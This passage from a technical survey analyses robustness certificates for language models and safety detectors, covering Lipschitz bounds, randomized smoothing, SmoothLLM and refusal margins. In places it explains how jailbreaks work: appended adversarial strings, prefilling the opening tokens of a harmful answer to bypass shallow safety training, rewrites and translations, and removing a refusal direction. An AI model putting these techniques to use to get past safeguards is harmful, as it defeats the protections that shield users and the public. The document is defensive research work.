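The slope at $x = 0$ is $aR^2$. With $a = 1$, attention multiplies a small change in $x$ by 100 when $R = 10$ and by 400 when $R = 20$. The slope grows without limit as the inputs get larger.

However, *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out that the set of possible inputs is finite, so their size has a maximum and attention has a finite constant on that set. But according to *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings*, the bound for inputs of limited size grows with the square root of the number of tokens, so each attention layer's bound is ten times as large for a prompt of 10,000 tokens as for one of 100.

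One way to get a smaller sensitivity bound is to compute it only near a particular input, as *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) does for single attention blocks. For a certificate, that bound must hold everywhere within the certified radius. Some of Du and Ma's distance estimates failed because they used the slope only at the input itself.

### Transformers trained with a limit

Another option is to build the limit into the model. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, changed the parts of the transformer that cause the trouble. With $N$ layers, each block's output replaces only a fraction of its input,

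$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

which has a constant of 1 if the block does. They divided the attention scores by $d$ instead of the usual $\sqrt{d}$, which keeps attention's constant at 1 as long as its input vectors have a standard size of 1. They also removed the normalisation layers, and after every training step they shrank any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen cap.

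The table shows the results for models with 145 million parameters on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly.

| Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.28 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.05 |
| 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.57 |
| 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.28 |

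With a bound of 10, accuracy is just over half that of ordinary training, and perplexity is 156 instead of 27. Matching ordinary training took four times as much text and a bound of $10^{264}$. With that bound, a margin of 1.03 certifies a radius of about $10^{-264}$, far below the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic, about $10^{-45}$.

The true sensitivity of that last model is probably far lower. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in its hidden states was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from its worst case. However, a certificate requires a proven bound, so it can't rely on this measurement.

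Even the bound of 10 gives a weak guarantee, because it limits the root mean square (RMS) of the changes across all entries of a vector. If only two of roughly 50,000 logits change, an RMS change of 1 allows the gap between them to shrink by about 316. With a bound of 10, an RMS change of 1 in the token vectors could therefore shrink a margin by more than 3,000. A margin of 1.03 certifies the output only against RMS changes of up to about 0.0003, in a model whose token vectors have an RMS of at most 1.

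A low bound did not hurt performance on a much easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text. A three-layer model with a bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a popular six-layer baseline, though Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. They also trained two small image classifiers to the same 45% accuracy, with bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The one with the lower bound kept more of its accuracy under attack. This supports the idea that lower bounds come with real robustness, but the comparison covers only one pair of models, and they were also trained with different algorithms.

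*LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz certificates to image models with a billion parameters, so size alone is not the obstacle. Its certified results are better than those of earlier methods on four datasets, including ImageNet. It uses no attention. Brau and colleagues explain that it instead moves information between parts of the image by shifting and rotating vectors, which never enlarges a change. They know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional image models, and consider Lipschitz limits on transformers better suited to stabilising training. More recent work, such as *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), studies which functions a transformer with a limited Lipschitz constant can approximate. Even a good answer would leave open whether training can find such a model without losing too much accuracy.

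### Certificates that fail because of rounding

A Lipschitz certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but real models round their numbers. Rounding can change a network's output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so the network that runs has no Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether the certificates are conservative enough to make up for this.

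Murray tested three small image classifiers with a certifier that had been formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. Murray started from a test image, used an attack to cross the decision boundary, and then repeatedly halved the distance back towards the image. This search found pairs of inputs that the model classified differently even though the certifier had ruled this out. In 32-bit arithmetic, these false certificates had radii between $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$, too small to matter in practice. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii were between 0.0004 and 0.009. Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the radii researchers normally use for these models, 0.141 to 0.3.

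Rounding errors can produce false robustness certificates when an attacker chooses the weights. Murray added a constant of a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and subtracted its effect in the output layer. The two changes almost cancel in exact arithmetic, but in 32-bit arithmetic the huge intermediate values cause large rounding errors. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false. The same method produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9%, for a classifier of small photographs.

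Murray fixes this by requiring the margin to exceed the largest change the Lipschitz bound allows plus a separate bound on the rounding error. The new check rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and it rejected few valid ones except on the photographs. It covers simple networks without attention. In a language model, the rounding term alone could exceed many margins. With logit changes as large as those Chu and colleagues measured, a margin below about 1.8 would not be certified, however small $L$ is.

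Errors in calculating $L$ matter too. Brau and colleagues point out that the most common way to estimate a spectral norm approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives an $L$ that is too small, and therefore a radius that is too large.

### Flat regions and sharp edges inside a model

A single constant for the whole network doesn't show how unevenly sensitive the network is. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved the hidden state after the first layer from its value for one prompt to its value for another. At 50 points along the way, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the last layer's output had moved.

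One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". The model's top predictions were "quiet" for the first and "a" for the second. The output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The gap between the logits of the two predicted tokens followed a similar curve. For prompts with nearly the same meaning, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a roughly even rate. The researchers conclude that the space contains wide stable regions with sharp edges, and that similar prompts tend to share a region.

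The researchers then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights showed almost straight lines. The pattern was weaker but still visible when the researchers changed the hidden state after the seventh layer. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. In the unrelated pairs, only the state at the last position changed, so the later layers still drew on the first prompt's earlier words. The end of the path therefore combined two prompts and may not resemble anything the model normally processes.

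*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) treats the flat regions as a form of error correction, in which later layers remove small disturbances. The experiments rotate the hidden state without changing its length, so a change in length cannot explain the response. The flat regions are more pronounced when more layers lie between the disturbance and the measurement.

This helps explain why global bounds are so pessimistic. The Lipschitz constant has to cover the steepest edge, even if most real prompts produce states well inside a flat region. Sharper edges raise the constant, so a larger model can have a worse bound even if most small disturbances barely affect it. But a flat region around a state doesn't guarantee robustness either, because the distance to the edge can't be inferred from the slope near the state. Janiak and colleagues followed paths towards the states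 of other prompts, and an attacker may find a much closer edge in another direction.

### Certificates for an inner hidden state

Certificates are much easier to obtain for the last few layers. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, repaired text classifiers built on BERT and DistilBERT, two older transformers. They adjusted the weights of the layer just below the classifier until it correctly labelled about 50 to 100 attacked texts that it had got wrong. Each repaired text then received a certified radius of

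$$\frac{m}{2L}, \qquad L = \|W\|\,\|W_c\|,$$

where $m$ is the correct label's lead, $W$ is the repaired layer's matrix and $W_c$ is the classifier's. The 2 could be $\sqrt{2}$, so the radius is somewhat smaller than necessary.

The radii are not vanishingly small because only two matrices enter the product. For classifying sentences as positive or negative, the median radius was 0.211 for DistilBERT and 0.016 for BERT. Hsu and colleagues attribute the difference to larger weight changes in BERT, but the norm of BERT's layer was already 13.4 before the repair, compared with 1.5 for DistilBERT's.

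They also disturbed the hidden states at random and found that labels first flipped at about 25 times the certified radius for DistilBERT and 250 to 400 times for BERT. They infer that the models are much more robust than the certificates guarantee. Random tests cannot establish that, because in 768 dimensions a random disturbance typically has to be about 28 times as long as one aimed straight at a flat boundary to reach it. The DistilBERT certificates may therefore be close to the true boundary distance, while the BERT certificates are probably about ten times too small.

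The certificates cover changes to the vector that enters the repaired layer, after all the attention layers, so they do not guarantee anything about changes to the text. Hsu and colleagues tested text changes separately, on attacked sentences that the repair had not used. DistilBERT's accuracy on these sentences rose from 22.3% to 69.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell from 98.2% to 91.4%.

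### A token swap is a jump

Even a good certificate for small changes to the token vectors would cover few real edits, because a token swap replaces a whole vector. Suppose two token vectors are a distance of 1 apart. Certifying that swapping them cannot flip the output requires a margin above $L\sqrt{2}$. With $L = 1{,}000$, the margin must exceed 1,414, but 95% of the margins Brett measured were below 6.15. A margin of 6.15 would be enough only if $L$ were below 4.3. In Newhouse and colleagues' model with a bound of 10, two full-size token vectors at right angles are about 4,000 times further apart than the change that a margin of 1.03 certifies.

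Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared the distances between token vectors with a different kind of guarantee. They added random noise to the weights of Qwen2.5-7B and found that with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.003, the model still responded safely to at least 90% of harmful requests. At the first layer, swapping a token has the same effect as changing the weights that store its vector, so tolerance to noise in the weights implies some tolerance to swaps. If the noisy model has an average safety score of $p$, its score after the swaps is at least

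$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{D}{\sigma}\right), \qquad D = \sqrt{\sum_i \|v_i - v_i'\|^2},$$

where $v_i$ and $v_i'$ are the old and new vectors of each swapped token and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The derivation uses randomized smoothing, which gives guarantees for a model's average behaviour under random noise.

With $p = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.003$, the guaranteed score stays above one half only if $D$ is below 0.0038. Token vectors in this model have 3,584 entries, so two tokens can differ by only about 0.00006 per entry. Chen and colleagues mention some pairs with small distances, including "hi" with and without a leading space and some punctuation marks and special tokens, but acknowledge that only a small fraction of swaps have negligible effects. A higher $\sigma$ would cover more swaps. The noise affected all the model's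 weights, but a swap matters only through the first layer, so noise in that layer alone might allow a stronger guarantee.

They call this analysis heuristic. It does not cover changes that alter how the text splits into tokens, such as the random capital letters some jailbreaks use.

Because prompts are discrete, one could in principle try every change instead of bounding their effect. With a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, a 20-token prompt has about five million variants with one token replaced and about 12 trillion with two replaced.

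### Certificates counted in edits

A certificate for text would be easier to interpret if it counted changes to the text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures the distance between two texts as the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. It bounds how much one such edit can change the lead of one class over another. If the lead over a rival class is $g$ and the bound is $G$, the number of edits certified against that rival is $g/G$, rounded down. The certified number for the text is the smallest of these across all rival classes.

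LipsLev works for convolutional classifiers, which slide a small window along the text. The tested models read individual characters and have a single convolutional layer. During training, the researchers divide each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, so that one edit can change the lead by at most 1. For each collection of texts, the table shows the version with the highest certified accuracy at one edit. A text counts as certified only if the model also classifies it correctly.

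| Task | Accuracy without edits | Accuracy under attack, 1 edit | Certified, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8% | 62.2% | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 69.7% | 45.3% | 18.7% | 1.8% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 74.6% | 67.4% | 31.4% | 5.9% |
| Fake news (Fake-News) | 98.0% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 75.3% |

The fake-news results come from only 50 texts, and the others from 1,000 each. For news topics, the researchers also tried every single edit, up to 85,686 per text, and found that the model correctly classified 62.1% of texts under all of them. The certificate thus misses more than a third of the texts that are robust. But it takes about a hundredth of a second per text, while trying every edit takes 29 seconds.

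The constraint greatly reduces accuracy. On the review sentences, a model trained without it reached about 87% in a validation test, compared with 67% for the constrained model. Always giving the same answer would score 56%. The unconstrained model had no certified texts, because a single edit could change its lead by up to 129 according to the bound.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues give two reasons why the method doesn't extend to transformers. The first is the missing Lipschitz constant of attention. The second is the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A single typo can change how a word is split and replace several tokens at once, and no one has a Lipschitz constant for that step. Transformers that read single characters would avoid the tokenizer, but they have performed poorly on such tasks.

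Many attacks also use far more edits than these certificates cover. Adding an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's" takes about 40 single-character edits, while certified accuracy is already below 14% at two edits on three of the four tasks.

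## Guarantees from voting over randomly altered prompts

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees without requiring a Lipschitz constant for the network. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input, takes the majority answer, and uses the lead in votes to calculate a size of change to the input that cannot overturn the majority. For text, the best-supported results cover about one to twelve edits on average. They apply to classifiers, not to a chat model's answers, and require thousands to a million model calls per text.

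### From a lead in votes to a radius

For images, the method adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel, classifies the result and repeats this many times. Let $p_A$ be the winner's share of the votes and $p_B$ the runner-up's. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the majority stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

$$R = \frac{s}{2}\big(Q(p_A) - Q(p_B)\big).$$

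$Q$ is the inverse of the normal distribution, so a standard normal variable falls below $Q(p)$ with probability $p$. With $s = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, $Q(p_A)$ is 1.28, $Q(p_B)$ is −1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) derives this result from a more general argument. A change of length $d$ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $d$, but the overlap between the old and new clouds limits how much the vote shares can change. Among all classifiers that would produce the observed votes, the most fragile has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that classifier, the winner's share falls to $\Phi(Q(p_A) - d/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. By the same reasoning, the runner-up's share rises to $\Phi(Q(p_B) + d/s)$. The two shares are equal when $d = R$. The argument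 requires no assumptions about the network's layers, so it also works for attention.

The margin here is a lead in votes, and each noisy copy counts as one vote whether its logit margin is 0.01 or 10. With two classes and a flat boundary, the radius computed from the votes equals the distance to the boundary. For example, an input at a distance of 0.64 gets 90% of the votes with $s = 0.5$, and the formula returns 0.64. With a curved boundary, the votes reflect the whole neighbourhood, so an input can lie next to a small pocket of wrong answers and still have a large radius. The guarantee covers only the majority answer, so the answer from a single run on the unaltered input can still flip.

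Nobody knows the exact vote shares, so a certificate uses a lower confidence limit on the winner's share, estimated from a sample. If all 1,000 sampled copies agree, the winner's true share is at least 99.5% with 99% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.3 for two classes and $s = 0.5$. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius increases to only about 2.0.

### Hiding words instead of adding noise

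Since a token swap replaces a whole vector, methods for text delete, mask or swap tokens at random instead of adding noise.

Masking has the simplest proof. Suppose a prompt has $n$ tokens, each copy shows a random $k$ of them, and an attacker has replaced $r$. A copy that shows none of the replaced tokens is identical to a copy of the original prompt, so the model gives the same answer. The chance of this is

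$$\rho = \binom{n-r}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

At worst, the attacker takes all the remaining copies, a share of $1 - \rho$, from the winner and gives them to the runner-up. The majority is therefore safe if

$$p_A - p_B > 2(1 - \rho).$$

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens and each masked copy shows ten of them. To certify the result against one replaced token, the winning answer must lead by more than 20 percentage points. For three replaced tokens, it must lead by 55 points. Seven replacements are impossible to certify, even with a unanimous vote. If the copies show half of the tokens or more, no vote can certify even one replacement. Majority voting with masks therefore works only if the model can still answer correctly when most of the text is missing.

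### SmoothLLM and its assumption about attacks

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applied voting to jailbreaks, mainly to defend against attacks that append a string of characters, found by automated search, to a harmful request. The method makes $N$ copies of the prompt, randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each, and generates a response to every copy. A judge decides which responses are jailbroken, and the system returns one from the majority.

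If each copy is safe with probability $\alpha$, the chance that at least half of them are safe is

$$\sum_{t = \lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\, \alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

With five copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the chances of exactly three, four and five safe copies are 20.5%, 41.0% and 32.8%, so the chance of a safe majority is 94%. Voting helps only if each copy is more likely than not to be safe. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the chance of a safe majority among five copies is 32%, which is worse than the 40% for a single copy.

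To calculate $\alpha$, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails exactly when at least $k$ characters of the appended string have changed. In their tests on Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, of which 95 belonged to the appended string. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. $\alpha$ is then 99% if $k = 5$ and about 78% if $k = 8$.

This guarantee is much weaker than Cohen's, which holds for every change up to a given size. SmoothLLM's guarantee holds only for attack strings with a known $k$, and an attacker can search for a string that tolerates more changes. Robey and colleagues adapted one attack to their defence and found it no more successful, but a better-designed attack might be.

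The defence needs $N$ model calls per prompt, typically up to 20, and it reduces accuracy. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the original prompt if at least one copy is safe avoided the loss on a test of instruction following. As described, this variant would return the jailbroken answer to an attacked prompt even when the altered copies were safe, so the vote formula does not apply to it.

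### Replacing the assumption with measurements

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested whether attacks really stop working after a certain number of changes. They found no such threshold. For Llama 2 with randomly swapped characters, the attack success rate after $k$ changes was approximately

$$0.292\, e^{-0.376 k} + 0.013.$$

This curve falls to 5% between five and six changes but never goes below 1.3%. The guarantee therefore assumes only that an attack with at least $k$ changed characters succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The chance that a copy is safe is then at least $(1 - \varepsilon)$ times the chance that at least $k$ of the attack's characters change.

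Kumarappan and Mehrotra's worked example sets $\varepsilon$ to 5%, which gives $k = 6$, and aims for a 95% chance of stopping the attack. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence changes 24 characters in each copy. Each copy is then safe with probability at least 93%. They recommend ten copies, although by their own formula three already give more than a 98% chance of stopping the attack.

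The weak point is the estimate of $\varepsilon$, which is an average over many attack strings, whereas the vote formula needs a value that holds for the particular string in use. An average of 5% could mean that every string succeeds on 5% of copies, in which case voting would stop nearly all attacks. It could also mean that one string in 20 succeeds on every copy, and adding more copies would not stop that string.

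The numbers also depend on how the defence alters the text. When it changed a block of adjacent characters instead of scattered ones, the fitted curve levelled off at 4.3%. Reaching 5% would take 28 changed characters in the string, more than the 24 the defence changes in the whole prompt. Both curves come from attacks on one 7-billion-parameter model, by attackers who did not adapt to the defence. The result is a more realistic forecast for known attacks, but not a worst-case guarantee.

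### Worst-case bounds for a harm detector

Chen and colleagues apply smoothing to a safety detector, a language model instructed to classify prompts as harmful or harmless. They calculate how far the share of randomly altered prompts it flags as harmful could fall if an attacker replaced $d$ tokens. They make no assumption about how the attack works.

Their method compares how likely each possible altered copy is under the original prompt and under the attacked one. It then assumes the worst, that the detector raises the alarm only on the copies that the attack makes rarest, up to the observed share of alarms $p_A$. No method can prove a better bound from $p_A$ alone. If each token is masked with probability $\beta$, the share of alarms after the attack is at least

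$$p_A - (1 - \beta^d),$$

because $\beta^d$ is the chance that the mask hides all $d$ replaced tokens.

In the main test, $\beta$ is only 0.1, so a replaced token stays visible in 90% of copies and a majority vote could not certify even one edit. Chen and colleagues instead treat a prompt as harmful if the share of copies that raise an alarm is at least 0.000046. By the formula, certifying one edit then requires alarms on just over 90% of copies of the original prompt, two edits require 99%, four require 99.995%, and five cannot be certified. When the researchers raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in a smaller comparison, the average certified radius fell to zero.

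On 50 harmful requests, the average radius ranged from 1.0 replaced tokens for a detector based on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 2.02 for one based on GPT-4o, with tokens swapped for random ones instead of masked. There is little room for improvement on such short requests. Chen and colleagues judged that replacing about three well-chosen tokens was enough, on average, to remove the harmful meaning, so the correct classification is stable for only 2.12 edits. A detector with a larger radius than that would also flag some harmless prompts. Repeating each request five times raised this limit to 14.6 edits, but the certified radius for Llama-3-8B reached only 6.8.

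They also tested a setting meant for appended attack strings. They left the first ten tokens of the request unaltered, assumed that the attacker could not change them, and added padding at the end. With $\beta = 0.25$, the certificates covered about 6.5 replacements after those ten tokens, while the attacks in the paper's other tests append 20 tokens. At $\beta = 1$, the radius becomes infinite because the detector no longer receives any of the text the attacker can change. A large radius is therefore of little use unless the detector can still distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

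Each certificate took a million altered copies. Running the detector would also take a lot of computation, because a prompt exactly at the threshold triggers an alarm on only about one in 22,000 copies. It takes 100,000 copies to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one alarm. Because the threshold is so low, even very rare mistakes on altered copies could block a harmless prompt. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold using harmless prompts, but they do not offer this as an independent estimate of how often false alarms would occur in use.

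### Why long texts are easier to certify

Larger radii are possible for long, redundant texts. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) delete words at random, at a rate that rises with the length of the text. Deletion lets them certify insertions and deletions as well as replacements, because texts of different lengths can shrink to the same shorter text. They tested the method on RoBERTa, an older and much smaller language model, which they trained to classify texts with missing words. A variant, AdaptDel+, chooses the deletion rate separately for each range of text lengths. The radius is the average number of word edits, counting wrongly classified texts as zero.

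| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | AdaptDel accuracy | AdaptDel radius | AdaptDel+ accuracy | AdaptDel+ radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings (Yelp) | 69.3% | 57.0% | 0.99 | 56.2% | 0.77 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.86 | 88.1% | 2.77 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.65 | 95.1% | 10.69 |
| Spam (SpamAssassin) | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.25 | 96.9% | 12.35 |

These are strong results for text certificates, given that the Lipschitz method LipsLev could rarely certify a film review against even two single-character edits. AdaptDel calls the model 5,000 times per text, but each call takes little compute because most of the words have been deleted, and the whole process takes about two to four seconds on one GPU.

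The spam filter lost almost no accuracy even though AdaptDel deleted at least 90% of the words, presumably because a spam email contains many signs that it is spam. Accuracy fell by 12 percentage points for predicting the exact number of stars in a review, which depends on finer distinctions. Harmful requests are usually much shorter than spam emails or reviews. At a deletion rate of 90%, an average of 0.6 words would remain from the six-word question "How do I kill a person?"

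### Certificates with gaps in the proof

For two methods aimed at larger language models, the proofs do not fully support the reported certificates. In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) replace random words with synonyms, group the altered copies by meaning, and count votes only in the largest group. With 1,000 copies per input, they report average radii for GPT-3.5 of 3.51 replaced words for news topics, 1.58 for sentences from film reviews and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. They do not give the accuracy without smoothing, so it is unknown how much smoothing lowers accuracy.

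The proof relies on the masking argument, in which a hidden word has no effect on the copy. But the method replaces words with synonyms, so a hidden word still affects the copy. If an attacker changes "good" to "bad", the copies may contain "fine" in one case and "poor" in the other, even though the changed word appears in neither. The calculation also assumes that whether a copy shows the changed words is independent of the model's answer, but an attacker would choose words for which this is false. Finally, the radius counts edits to a shortened input, from which a language model has removed the less important words. One edit to the full text could change which words remain, and so count as several edits to the shortened version. The radii are therefore better read as estimates than as guarantees.

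Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the largest claim of protection against jailbreaks in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*. They trained Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from partial text, then took a majority vote over 100,000 copies of the user's request, each showing 70% of its tokens. They report an average certified radius of 14.6 token edits against one common attack, and 94.1% accuracy on harmless questions, compared with 96.5% without the defence.

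The radius of 14.6 edits cannot be right. The proof derives the condition above, a lead of more than $2(1 - \rho)$, but the theorem states it as $1 - 2\rho$, which is lower by 1. With 70% of the tokens visible, $\rho$ is 0.3 for a single edit, so the proof requires a lead of 140 percentage points, which is impossible, while the theorem requires only 40. Even the mistaken condition allows at most seven edits with 100,000 votes and the paper's confidence level of 99.9%.

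The correct condition guarantees much less. With 30% of the tokens visible, it allows at most one edit, and the reported accuracy on harmless questions falls to 68.2%. With 10% visible, it allows up to six edits, but accuracy on the academic test MMLU is 34.2%, compared with 25% for guessing. The accuracy figures are also inconsistent. The paper describes MMLU as its measure of accuracy on harmless questions, yet at 70% visibility one table gives 94.1% and another 67.9%. These results do not establish a useful guarantee, though training on partial text may still be a good idea, since every masking certificate depends on how well the model performs when words are missing.

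### Edits and rewrites

Many jailbreaks change far more of a prompt than any of these certificates cover. Translating a request replaces every word, and hiding it in a story may add hundreds. Chen and colleagues' certificates cover replacements but not insertions or deletions. SmoothLLM has a similar weakness in practice. It only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 of an attack that uses another language model to rewrite the request.

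A certificate can also apply to a wrong decision, such as failing to flag a harmful request. A correct decision to flag a prompt may also become wrong within the certified radius. If the detector flags "How do I kill a person?" with a certificate of one edit, it must also flag "How do I kill a process?" A guarantee for the detector does not cover what the chat model writes if a prompt gets through.

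Chen and colleagues suggest that future certificates might measure distance by meaning instead of by tokens. Smoothing would then need random alterations that often turn two phrasings of the same request into the same text, and a proof of how often this happens. That proof is easy for masking when two prompts differ by a few words in known positions. But an English request and its Zulu translation may have no words in common, so masking is sure to make them identical only if it hides every word.

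## Whether margins predict resistance to jailbreaks

The margin between refusing and complying predicts the outcome of a jailbreak fairly well if researchers measure it on the prompt the attacker sends. A large margin on the plain harmful request is weak evidence that the model will resist an attack, because attacks shift the margin by very different amounts in different models.

### From two tokens to two sets of answers

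A jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer gives harmful help, however the model words it. A model can word a refusal or a compliant answer in many ways, so the relevant boundary separates a large set of refusals from a large set of compliant answers. The Decision Potential Surface compares only the two most likely complete answers, so it may miss this boundary, since both can be refusals.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) define a suitable margin in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. If $y_r$ is a refusal and $y_h$ a helpful answer to the prompt $x$, the refusal margin is

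$$m(x) = \log p(y_r \mid x) - \log p(y_h \mid x).$$

A positive margin means the refusal is more likely. If both answers were single tokens, the margin would be the difference between their logits.

The paper is about over-refusal, where a model rejects a harmless request that looks dangerous, such as "How do I kill a process?" The margin should be negative for such requests. Chao Chen and colleagues show that training a model to refuse harmful requests can also raise the margin on harmless ones. This happens if a training step has more in common with learning to refuse the harmless request than with learning to answer it.

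Their definition compares one particular refusal with one particular helpful answer. That suits training data, where each prompt comes with a fixed answer, but it can mislead about jailbreaks. As with the three Yes answers in the chess example, splitting a probability among many wordings makes each one look unlikely. Adding up the probabilities within each set avoids this. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, the margin between the two sets is

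$$M(x) = \log \frac{P(\text{refusal} \mid x)}{P(\text{harmful answer} \mid x)} = \log \frac{0.9}{0.1} \approx 2.2.$$

Length also distorts the comparison of single answers. If every token has a probability of 90%, a 20-token refusal has a log-probability of −2.1 and a 300-token helpful answer has a log-probability of −31.6. The margin is then 29.5 in favour of refusing, only because the refusal is shorter.

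Measuring $M(x)$ requires sampling many answers and judging each one. Checking the first token takes much less compute, and many studies use it or the first few words instead.

### Why the opening words mislead

Safety training affects the opening of an answer particularly strongly. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a Gemma model began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable".

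Starting an answer with a few words of refusal can make even a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Ordinary text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to provide what was refused, so safety training can produce a good score by changing little more than the first few words of an answer.

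To test whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the trained and base models' predictions at each position in the same harmful answers. The predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than at later ones. When they supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer, the trained models' rate of harmful answers rose quickly from near zero to over 50%. The first-token margin on the original request hadn't changed, but it no longer mattered because the model no longer generated that token.

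The researchers plausibly attribute this shallowness to how models are trained. People who write training examples don't usually begin a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) instead attributes the problem to token-by-token generation, in which a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written.

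A refusal and a compliant answer can also begin with the same token. For example, a model might give "I" a probability of 99% and "Sure" 1%, a logit margin of 4.6. If it continues "I" with "cannot" 60% of the time and "can" 40% of the time, it complies in about 41% of cases, and the margin between refusing and complying is only 0.4. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a real case in which a model refused the plain request with an answer that began with "I". Under a jailbreak, its answer began with "I cannot fulfill your request" but then gave the harmful help. A measure based on the first token showed almost no difference between the two answers.

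Later work suggests that depth varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how much training lowers the log-probability of each token in a harmful answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, a standard method lowered it by an average of 3.3, a factor of about 27, and a staged method lowered it by an average of 9.0, a factor of about 8,100. A factor of 27 per token is substantial, so even the standard method had an effect beyond the opening. However, the test uses fixed harmful texts, and a model that assigns them low probability may still be able to write others.

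*SAVeR²* (2026) also reports that its training method makes the model differ greatly from the base model throughout the answer, with little change on harmless data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) instead deliberately concentrates the effect of training in a few places. Its model first writes an assessment of the request and then a decision that governs the rest of the answer. For that model, the margin at the decision token should be more informative than the one at the first token. According to a survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the evidence for shallow training holds only in selected models and settings, so a first-token margin needs checking against complete answers for each new model.

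### Directions for refusal and harmfulness

A margin inside the network might avoid the dependence on wording. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction in the space of hidden states largely controls refusal. To find it, researchers average the hidden states of harmful prompts, subtract the average for harmless ones and scale the result to unit length:

$$v = \frac{\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}}{\|\bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}\|}.$$

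Removing this direction from the hidden states stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

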